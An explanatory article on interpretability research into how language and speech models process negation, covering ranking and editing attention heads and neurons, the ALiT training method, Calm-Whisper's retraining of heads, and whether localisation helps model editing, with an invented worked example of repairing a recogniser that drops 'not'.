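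The test covered eight models and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without negation. When the question was negated, the models repeated the same answer in 37 per cent (Gemma 3 27B) to 71 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. The rate was 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as one city replacing another.

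Some of these repetitions may not be failures to process negation. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user more likely meant. The filter checked that questions were grammatical and had a clear meaning but, by design, did not check whether they were natural.

Two patterns suggest that models had particular trouble avoiding answers they were already inclined to give. They were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, such as "Paris" for capitals, and repetition was much more common when one of these was the answer it had to avoid.

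### Five heads and 256 neurons

To find the units responsible, Yoon and colleagues studied cases where the models had changed their answer successfully, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The effect of "not" reached the end of the prompt mostly through words like "the capital of", and hardly any of it arrived directly. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the effect travels through the negated phrase. At the end of the prompt, negation shifted the vector in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. This was much less effective in Llama and Qwen, so a single "negation direction" at this position may not be a general property of language models.

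They then ranked the heads and neurons in the layers above. A head's score was the size of the change in its attention weights when the prompt contained a negation. A neuron's score was

S = Δm × ∂g/∂m,

where Δm is the change in its activity under negation and g is the model's preference for the new answer over the original one. This estimates how much the neuron contributes to the changed answer, much as Arora and colleagues' scores did for verb agreement.

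The team kept the top five heads and the top 256 of 353,280 neurons. In new negated prompts, they reset these units to their values without negation and measured how far g moved back towards its level without negation. For example, if g is 4 with negation and −6 without it, an intervention that lowers g to 0.5 covers 3.5 of the 10 points, or 35 per cent.

| Units reset in Gemma 3 12B | Return towards the original preference | Random units, same layers | Original answer came back |
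|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% |

Without any intervention, the model gave the original answer in 4.6 per cent of cases. The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B gave similar results. But resetting all 261 units undoes only about a third of the change in preference, which means that much of the effect of negation passes through other parts of the model.

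The scores support the same conclusion. The top 1 per cent of neurons account for 39.7 per cent of the total positive score, and the top 10 per cent, or about 35,000 neurons, account for 75.5 per cent. The attention changes are spread even more widely, with the top 1 per cent of heads accounting for only 4.1 per cent.

### What these units do

Some of the heads retrieve the original answer less strongly. Head 13 in layer 31 normally gives 36.3 per cent of its attention to words like "Spain", which lead the model to "Madrid". This falls to 8.6 per cent when the model successfully changes its answer. Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and promote cities in general. The neurons then promote particular cities.

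No single unit here comes close to controlling the answer. Restoring what head 13 normally takes from "Spain" moved the preference only 0.8 per cent of the way back. The neurons involved also vary with the subject matter, whereas a general negation neuron should rank highly for every subject. When Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each kind of question, such as capitals or occupations, the top 256 shared an average of only 21.5 per cent with the overall top 256.

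The two studies differ on the balance between construction and suppression. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on the 256 neurons, the probability of the original answer fell by a factor of several thousand on average, while that of the new answer fell by a factor of about three. So these neurons changed the outcome mainly by suppression, whereas Zhou and colleagues found more construction. Both results may be right, because Zhou and colleagues inspected attention outputs in the middle layers, and Yoon and colleagues intervened on neurons in higher layers. The prompts also differ, since "not an amphibian" describes a group that a model can represent, while "not the capital of Spain" includes almost every city in the world.

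When the model failed, the same units were active but responded more weakly. Head 13's attention to words like "Spain" fell only to 17.2 per cent in those cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the model succeeded. Doubling the neurons' response to negation made the model abandon the repeated answer in about 41 per cent of 606 failures, while reducing the contribution of the retrieving heads did so in only 5 per cent.

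Yoon and colleagues found no sign that the model repeats an answer because these heads retrieve it too strongly. In prompts without negation, the heads gave no more support to answers that the model later repeated than to those it later changed.

### Training against repetition

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the model's own response to negation and exaggerates it. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The training target is

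target = logits(original) + β × [logits(negated) − logits(original)],

with β as small as possible, but at least 1, such that some other answer beats the original one by a set margin. The margin equals the lead that the top answer had without negation, so a more confident model has to make a larger correction.

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without negation, a lead of 4. With negation, "Madrid" drops to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7, so the model still outputs "Madrid". The target scores are 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris". When β = 8/3, "Paris" leads by 4, with 8.67 against 4.67. Training moves the model towards these scores and penalises any change in its answers to the original questions.

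The team trained Gemma 3 12B on one collection of factual questions. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1 to 96.6 per cent on new questions from that collection, and from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent on the five other collections. The model's average on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.7. Ordinary training on example answers increased the share of changed answers about as much, but the model came to rely on a few stock replies. Two other methods that penalised the original answer often produced answers of the wrong kind.

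ALiT's results don't confirm that negation depends on the five heads and 256 neurons. The training adjusted attention and feed-forward weights throughout the model and used a target based only on output scores. Someone could have designed this training method from the behavioural results alone.

### How good a detector would one neuron be?

A negation detector must have high precision (most of what activates it is negation) and high recall (most negations activate it). Suppose a test set has 1,000 negated sentences, 600 with "not" and 400 with other forms. A neuron fires for all 600 and for none of the 400. It also fires for 50 non-negated sentences with "not only". Its precision is 600/650 ≈ 0.92 and its recall is 600/1,000 = 0.60. If "not" were the only form of negation tested, its recall would be 1.

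*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives formulas for such a test, but with the names "precision" and "recall" swapped. It measures how well a description, such as "negation", predicts a neuron's activity, so the description's precision for this neuron would be 0.60 and its recall 0.92.

The test sentences should separate the word "not" from the meaning of negation:

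| Sentence | Contains "not" or "n't" | Denies that she called |
|---|---|---|
| She did not call. | yes | yes |
| She never called. | no | yes |
| She was unable to call. | no | yes |
| It isn't true that she didn't call. | twice | no |
| She not only called but wrote. | yes | no |

A unit that detects the cue "not" would match the middle column, and a unit that represents the meaning of the whole sentence would match the last. Double negation is especially useful because the two cues cancel out, so a unit that only adds them up would give the wrong result.

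The studies by Mofael, Zhou, Yoon and their colleagues don't report these figures for any single neuron. Mofael and colleagues cover contractions and "never" but leave double negation for later work. Zhou and colleagues exclude "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Yoon and colleagues use four forms, all separate words or contractions. An older paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, shows the risk of labelling a neuron without such a test. It labels one neuron in a recurrent translation network "negation" from the ten words that activated it most, but these include "or", "whether" and "appeal".

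A single-neuron detector for negation remains unproven, and its plausibility depends on which of the three units is meant. A cue unit for "not" would be unsurprising, since neurons that respond to particular words are common, and the sparse feature in Gemma 3 4B comes close to being one. Some heads have attention patterns suited to tracking scope, but the evidence that models rely on them is weak. For answers, the evidence suggests that many units act together, and that which units are involved changes with the topic of the question.

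### When "not" is spoken

In text, "not" is usually a single token, so a neuron can detect it at one position. A spoken "not" that lasts a fifth of a second covers ten frames, none of which contains the whole word. A unit that detects the word in a speech model therefore depends on earlier layers to combine the [n], the vowel and the [t].

Contractions make negation harder to detect in speech. The "n't" in "can't" may last only a few frames, and in fluent speech the [t] often has no audible release. Listeners then rely partly on the vowel, which many speakers reduce in "can" but not in "can't". A speech model might use that vowel too, so a unit that responds to "not" could miss "can't". Similar-sounding words can also cause false positives. "Knot" sounds like "not", "know" sounds like "no", and "now" and "nod" sound similar to "not".

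Rarity also makes it difficult to reach high precision frame by frame. Suppose "not" fills 0.5 per cent of all frames, and a neuron fires in 60 per cent of those frames and in 1 per cent of the rest. Its precision is

0.6 × 0.005 / (0.6 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.23.

Although the neuron is sixty times as likely to fire on "not" as elsewhere, more than three-quarters of its activity would be unrelated to that word.

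A speech model's training also affects which of the three units it could have. A model that only transcribes has to detect "not" well enough to write it down, but it doesn't need to work out what is negated. HuBERT doesn't answer questions, so it can't have a unit that changes the answer. An audio language model can have all three, but its text decoder may process "not" with units it learned from text. If it answers wrongly after "can't", it may have misrecognised the word as "can".

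The speech experiments described in earlier sections don't isolate negation. The probes by He and colleagues come closest, because they test words like "ever" that usually need a negative or similar context, but they read whole layers and so cannot locate a unit.

A good test could use "The train is not leaving" and "The train is now leaving". The sentences have opposite implications but nearly the same sounds and length, so their frames can be aligned for patching, which is difficult when one sentence has an extra "not". A cue unit should respond to "not" in the first recording and to "isn't" in a third, but not to "now". An experimenter could then ask an audio language model whether the train is leaving, and patch the unit's activity from one recording into the other. If the answer switched between "no" and "yes", the unit would also affect the answer. The experimenter could repeat the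 test with the same sentences in writing to find out whether the unit works on sound or on text.

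## Editing a speech model through selected units

If a search found the units that a speech model uses to recognise "not", an engineer could try to repair a model that misses the word by changing only those units. Researchers have already tried such edits on speech models with other faults. A successful edit does not by itself show that the chosen units caused the fault, so that claim needs separate evidence.

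### Temporary and permanent edits

Temporary edits, such as silencing emotion neurons, patching Whisper's repetition head and steering sparse features, change activations while the model runs but leave the weights unchanged. An engineer can switch them off or apply them only to some recordings. Permanent edits change the weights, as when Lin and colleagues erased gender neurons or pruned MelHuBERT.

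Some temporary edits can be reproduced exactly by permanently changing the model's weights. Doubling a neuron's activity on every input is equivalent to doubling its value vector, and zeroing a head's output is equivalent to zeroing the weights that multiply it. Retraining a unit is more flexible, because a head can learn to respond differently to noise while treating speech much as before, whereas ablating it removes its output for both.

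### What a targeted edit has to achieve

The usual tests come from work on changing facts in text models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use three scores, each with a maximum of 1. The rewrite score measures whether the intended change happens:

rewrite = (p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings. The neighbourhood score measures whether similar facts stay the same:

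neighbourhood = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|),

with p and p′ now taken from a prompt about a related subject.

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model place Paris in Italy. If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.02 to 0.90 after "Paris is located in", the rewrite score is 0.88/0.98 ≈ 0.90. If it also rises from 0.02 to 0.30 after "Marseille is located in", the neighbourhood score is only 1 − 0.28/0.98 ≈ 0.71.

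Edits often do better on simple rewordings than on harder tests. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 90 per cent of edits still worked after a paraphrase, but only about 50 per cent extended to facts that follow from the edit. For example, a model edited to give Harvard as someone's university should also give Boston as the city where they studied. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces some failures to later attention heads that still carry the original answer to the end of the prompt. Zeroing those heads made the new answer more likely, but only partly solved the problem.

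Edits to a speech model need similar tests. An edit should produce the intended change for new speakers, microphones and sentences, without affecting how the model handles similar-sounding words or its other abilities. It should also work better than the same edit applied to random units. This last condition matters only for the claim that the chosen units are special, since an engineer who just wants fewer errors can use any units that work.

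### Calming Whisper's heads

Whisper large-v3 often writes text when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) gave it 8,732 short clips of city sounds, such as street music and air conditioners, and it produced text for 99.97 per cent of them. For more than half of the clips, it wrote "so". Conformer-CTC, a different type of recogniser, produced text for only 13.52 per cent.

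They looked for the cause in the decoder's self-attention heads, which they number from 0 to 19, and masked one number at a time. Masking 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11 or 19 lowered the rate of invented text, with number 1 cutting it by more than 30 per cent. Masking any of the other twelve raised the rate, which they take as a sign that those heads handle noise well. But only about three clips had produced no text before masking, so the rate could hardly rise.

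The paper describes these as 20 heads, but the decoder has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 layers. When Wang and colleagues later retrained a numbered head, they retrained the head with that number in every layer, 32 heads in all. If the masking worked the same way, each test also masked 32 heads at once. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so each group of 32 is a rather arbitrary slice of the decoder.

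The team then masked combinations of heads. In a separate experiment, they left all heads active but retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer and froze the rest of Whisper. They trained on 105 hours of noise, music and other non-speech sounds paired with empty transcripts. The last two columns of the table give word error rates on clear and harder recordings of English read aloud.

| Change to Whisper | Noise clips with invented text | Errors, clear speech | Errors, harder speech |
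|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1 and 6 masked | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| Heads 1 and 11 masked | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Heads 6 and 11 masked | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
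| Whole decoder retrained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The effects of masking individual heads aren't additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone. Masking head 0 helped by itself, but adding it to the best set of three worsened every measure. Ranking heads by testing them one at a time is therefore a poor way to choose which set to change.

Retraining worked much better than masking. After five passes through the training data, the share of clips with invented text fell by more than 80 points, while errors on speech rose by less than 0.1 points. The number of clips with more than five invented tokens fell from 742 to 91.

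This is a strong practical result, but the tests were limited. All the speech was English, and Wang and colleagues didn't test recordings that mix speech with long noisy pauses, even though such pauses motivated the study. An edit that makes Whisper output nothing during noise might also make it miss a quiet speaker. The training noise came from different collections than the test noise, which helps show that the edit works on new sounds. But Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same clips that produced the final score, so the true improvement may be somewhat smaller.

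The evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker. Retraining the whole decoder gave a word error rate of 100 per cent, the same as a model that writes nothing. Training only on empty transcripts favours empty output, and a model with more adjustable weights can learn to write nothing for any audio. Retraining heads 1, 6 and 11 may have preserved speech recognition only because they are a small part of the decoder. Retraining three random head numbers would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

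### Removing heads that hurt a detector

Removing heads can improve performance without retraining. Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection*, studied systems that distinguish real voices from computer-generated ones. They froze the base versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 and trained a linear probe on each layer's average vector. They then removed the twelve heads, one at a time, from the layer with the best probe, which was layer 7 in WavLM and layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0.

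In WavLM, removing head 8, 0 or 6 raised the equal error rate by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Most other heads had little effect when removed, and removing some lowered the error. Mallat and colleagues then removed the least useful heads together.

| Model | Heads removed | Error before | Error after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 3 of 12 | 5.66% | 4.92% | 13% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4 of 12 | 6.85% | 5.31% | 22% |

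They ranked the heads on one sample of recordings and measured the errors on others, which avoids a weakness of *Calm-Whisper*. The synthetic voices in both samples came from generators that were not used to train the probe. Removing the heads one at a time also had similar effects on voices from 16 other generators. In wav2vec 2.0, removing a harmful head lowered the error on those voices by 2 to 3 points.

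Whether a head hurts detection of generated speech depends partly on which program generated the voice. Head 5 in WavLM's layer 7 hurt detection for most generators but helped for one, and all four heads removed from wav2vec 2.0 had similarly mixed effects. Removing a head could therefore make detection worse for a new voice generator.

The problem may also come from the probe rather than the heads. WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 weren't trained to detect synthetic speech, so their heads can't be inherently built to hinder detection. The probe may have learned to rely on a head's output because it helped identify speech from the generators in the training data, even though it was misleading for other generators. If so, training the probe on more generators might work as well as removing the heads.

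A classifier using any single head in WavLM's layer 7 could identify, with 76 to 82 per cent accuracy, which of eight generators had produced a voice, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Yet some of these heads helped detection and others hurt it, so the classifier's accuracy would have been a poor guide to which heads to remove.

### Changing the language without choosing units

Some edits work without selecting neurons or heads. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) found that when a speaker switched languages in a recording, models that transcribe speech sounds tended to impose one language's sounds on the other, for example by writing a French "r" in the English word "right".

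The researchers computed the average activation vector for each of 16 languages. Differences between these averages span 15 directions, which they call the language subspace. To move a recording towards language B, they replaced each frame's vector h with

h − P(h) + P(c_B),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the language subspace, and c_B is the average vector for language B. The rest of h stays the same.

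They tried this on Whisper large-v3, which picks a language before it starts to transcribe. They edited every audio frame in the encoder's upper blocks, from block 21 to the last. In the table, A is the language spoken, B is the intended new language and C is a third language. The figures are changes in the probability that Whisper gives to each language.

| Edit | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
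| Towards B | −0.45 | +0.20 |
| Towards C | −0.45 | +0.01 |
| Towards the average of all 16 languages | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Same-sized change in a random subspace | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The random subspace and the third language make this a well-controlled test. After the edit towards B, Whisper picked B for 28 per cent of the recordings and wrote the transcript in that language. Some of these transcripts were translations, while others spelled the sounds of A in B's script. When the researchers gave the decoder the correct language marker, the transcript stayed in A and its character error rate rose by only 0.02. So the edit changed Whisper's choice of language but left the encoder's information about the words largely intact.

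Yanuka and colleagues also adapted the method to repair their phone recognisers. They inserted the language information that the model computes from a two-second window around each frame, instead of a language's average. On natural recordings that switch language, this removed 58 per cent of the interference in one recogniser and 36 per cent in the other. Error rates on single-language speech changed by no more than 0.35 percentage points. Running the recogniser only on short windows removed more of the interference, but raised single-language error rates by 1 to 3 points.

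The repair didn't help with 43 languages that were absent from the training data. These experiments show that an engineer can make a fairly precise edit to language identity without finding individual neurons responsible for it. They don't show that language identity is spread over many neurons, because the researchers didn't look for individual ones. An edit to grammar might be harder to confine to a few directions.

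### Does locating a property help with editing it?

The main objection to unit-based editing comes from Hase and colleagues, who studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a text model, completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, which Modica and Landin later applied to speech, to measure how strongly each feed-forward layer could restore the right answer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and checked whether edits worked best where tracing had located the fact.

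The tracing results did not predict how well edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts in other layers.

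ROME succeeds so often that tracing has little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning and other editing goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation. It explained the most when the edit closely resembled tracing, with noise added to the subject of the prompt. They attribute the weak link to each layer adding to the vector it receives, which lets an edit in one layer override information from another. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, which is different from where an engineer can best change it.

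Their study compares whole layers, but Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They repeated an experiment that makes a text model answer more truthfully by steering 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen with probes. With simple steering, the chosen heads clearly beat random sets of 16. But when the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched that result, and none of the five had a high probe score.

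Training can give a head a new function, whereas ablation can only remove what the head already does. A successful trained edit therefore shows what training can make a unit do, which may be unrelated to the unit's original role. *Calm-Whisper* retrains its selected heads, which is a much more powerful edit than masking them, so the lack of a comparison with randomly chosen heads is important.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the outcome depends on how researchers locate a fact. They agree that tracing effects on the output often leads to edits no better than updating the whole model. Their edits worked better when they targeted the layers that add a fact to the model's representation of the fact's subject. For athletes, they used probes to find the layers where the athlete's sport quickly became readable, then trained only those feed-forward layers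 to give a different sport.

These edits held up better when the questions were changed to multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues retrained an edited model on half of the original facts, the other half was also less likely to return than after other edits. These results are good evidence that localisation can help, at least for whole layers and for facts. They suggest looking for the layer of a speech recogniser where a word first becomes readable, as well as for units with a large effect on the transcript.

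Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating by Old Maps* that the parts of a text model that matter for a task change during training, particularly in attention, which makes it harder to choose which parts to retrain. They located 800 weight matrices that Mistral-7B uses for a task and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training 800 random matrices. Results were much better when they first trained the whole model, located the important parts afterwards, and then trained only those parts from the original starting point.

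They argue that localisation works better for knowledge in feed-forward layers, which change less. They tested this by making a model forget something. For facts about biology, the located matrices scored 73.6 per cent on forgetting and the random ones 71.6. For copying repeated sequences, which relies on attention, the scores were 95.5 and 95.2. Both gaps are small, so the results only weakly support the distinction. Still, the overall result gives another reason to suspect that random heads might have worked in *Calm-Whisper*.

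### A worked example: a recogniser that drops "not"

Suppose a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe English sometimes writes "The shop is open" when the speaker says "The shop is not open". This example and all its numbers are invented.

The engineer starts with recordings of many speakers and sentences. She makes a second version of each recording with "not" quieter, so that the model drops it. The two versions have the same length, so their frames line up for patching. She also records the sentences with "now" in place of "not", and others that contain neither word. She divides the recordings into three groups, one for finding units, one for tuning the edit and one for the final test. No speaker or sentence appears in more than one group.

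Next, to find neurons that carry the missing information, she runs the model on the quiet version and sets one neuron at a time to its value from the clear version. Testing every neuron would take too long, so she first ranks them by estimated effect, as Yoon and colleagues did for negation in text. Among the top hundred is a neuron in layer 9, called A here, and setting it alone often brings the word back.

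A neuron is a reasonable first choice to edit. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), an edit to a feed-forward neuron can be strong and local, while a change to an attention head's values has a diluted effect.

Before editing neuron A, the engineer checks which other words activate it. It also responds to "now", which begins with the same consonant and a similar vowel. A second neuron, B, responds to the glide at the end of "now".

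| Word | A | B | A doubled | A + (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "not" | 4.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Quiet "not" | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| "Now" | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Other words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the later layers favour "not" when the signal is above 2.5. Doubling A raises the signal for the quiet "not" above this threshold, but it does the same for "now", so "The shop is now open" may become "The shop is not open". A smaller factor, between 1.67 and 1.79, would separate the average values, but ordinary differences between speakers would easily cross such a narrow gap.

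Switching A off would be no better, because the model would lose evidence for both words. Attention heads can have the same problem. *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models* (2024) argues that each head holds many word associations at once, so switching off a head would not remove just one of them. It proposes rotating the head's output towards the wanted words instead.

The last column of the table shows a similar solution for neurons. Adding the difference A − B strengthens the quiet "not" and slightly weakens "now". The engineer can make this permanent by changing two value vectors:

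**v**_A → 2**v**_A, **v**_B → **v**_B − **v**_A.

If neurons A and B have activities a and b, the edit adds (a − b)**v**_A to their joint output, a**v**_A + b**v**_B. The edit now uses a direction across two neurons, although the search began with one.

For the final test, she uses 10,000 naturally spoken sentences of ten words each, from new speakers. Of these, 500 contain "not" and 400 contain "now". Context also affects the transcript, so doubling A does not change every "now". The table counts sentences in which the model drops or adds a "not". For comparison, she applies the same kind of edit to 19 random pairs of neurons from layer 9 with similar activity, and tunes the strength separately for each pair.

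| Error | Before | A doubled | A − B added | Best random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" dropped | 60 | 15 | 20 | 57 |
| "Now" written as "not" | 2 | 80 | 3 | 2 |
| "Not" added elsewhere | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 71 | 106 | 33 | 68 |

Doubling A fixes three-quarters of the original errors but makes the model worse overall. Adding the difference cuts the total by more than half. The usual word error rate would show neither result, because the totals change by fewer than 40 words in 100,000, or less than 0.04 percentage points.

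The engineer should accept the second edit only if it passes further checks. Contractions such as "isn't" may use other neurons, so she has to count them separately. "Knot" sounds the same as "not", so the model must still choose the spelling from context. Overall errors should not rise for different accents or noisy recordings. If a random pair of neurons had also brought the total down to about 33, the edit would be just as useful, but she would have no grounds for claiming that the model recognises "not" in A and B.
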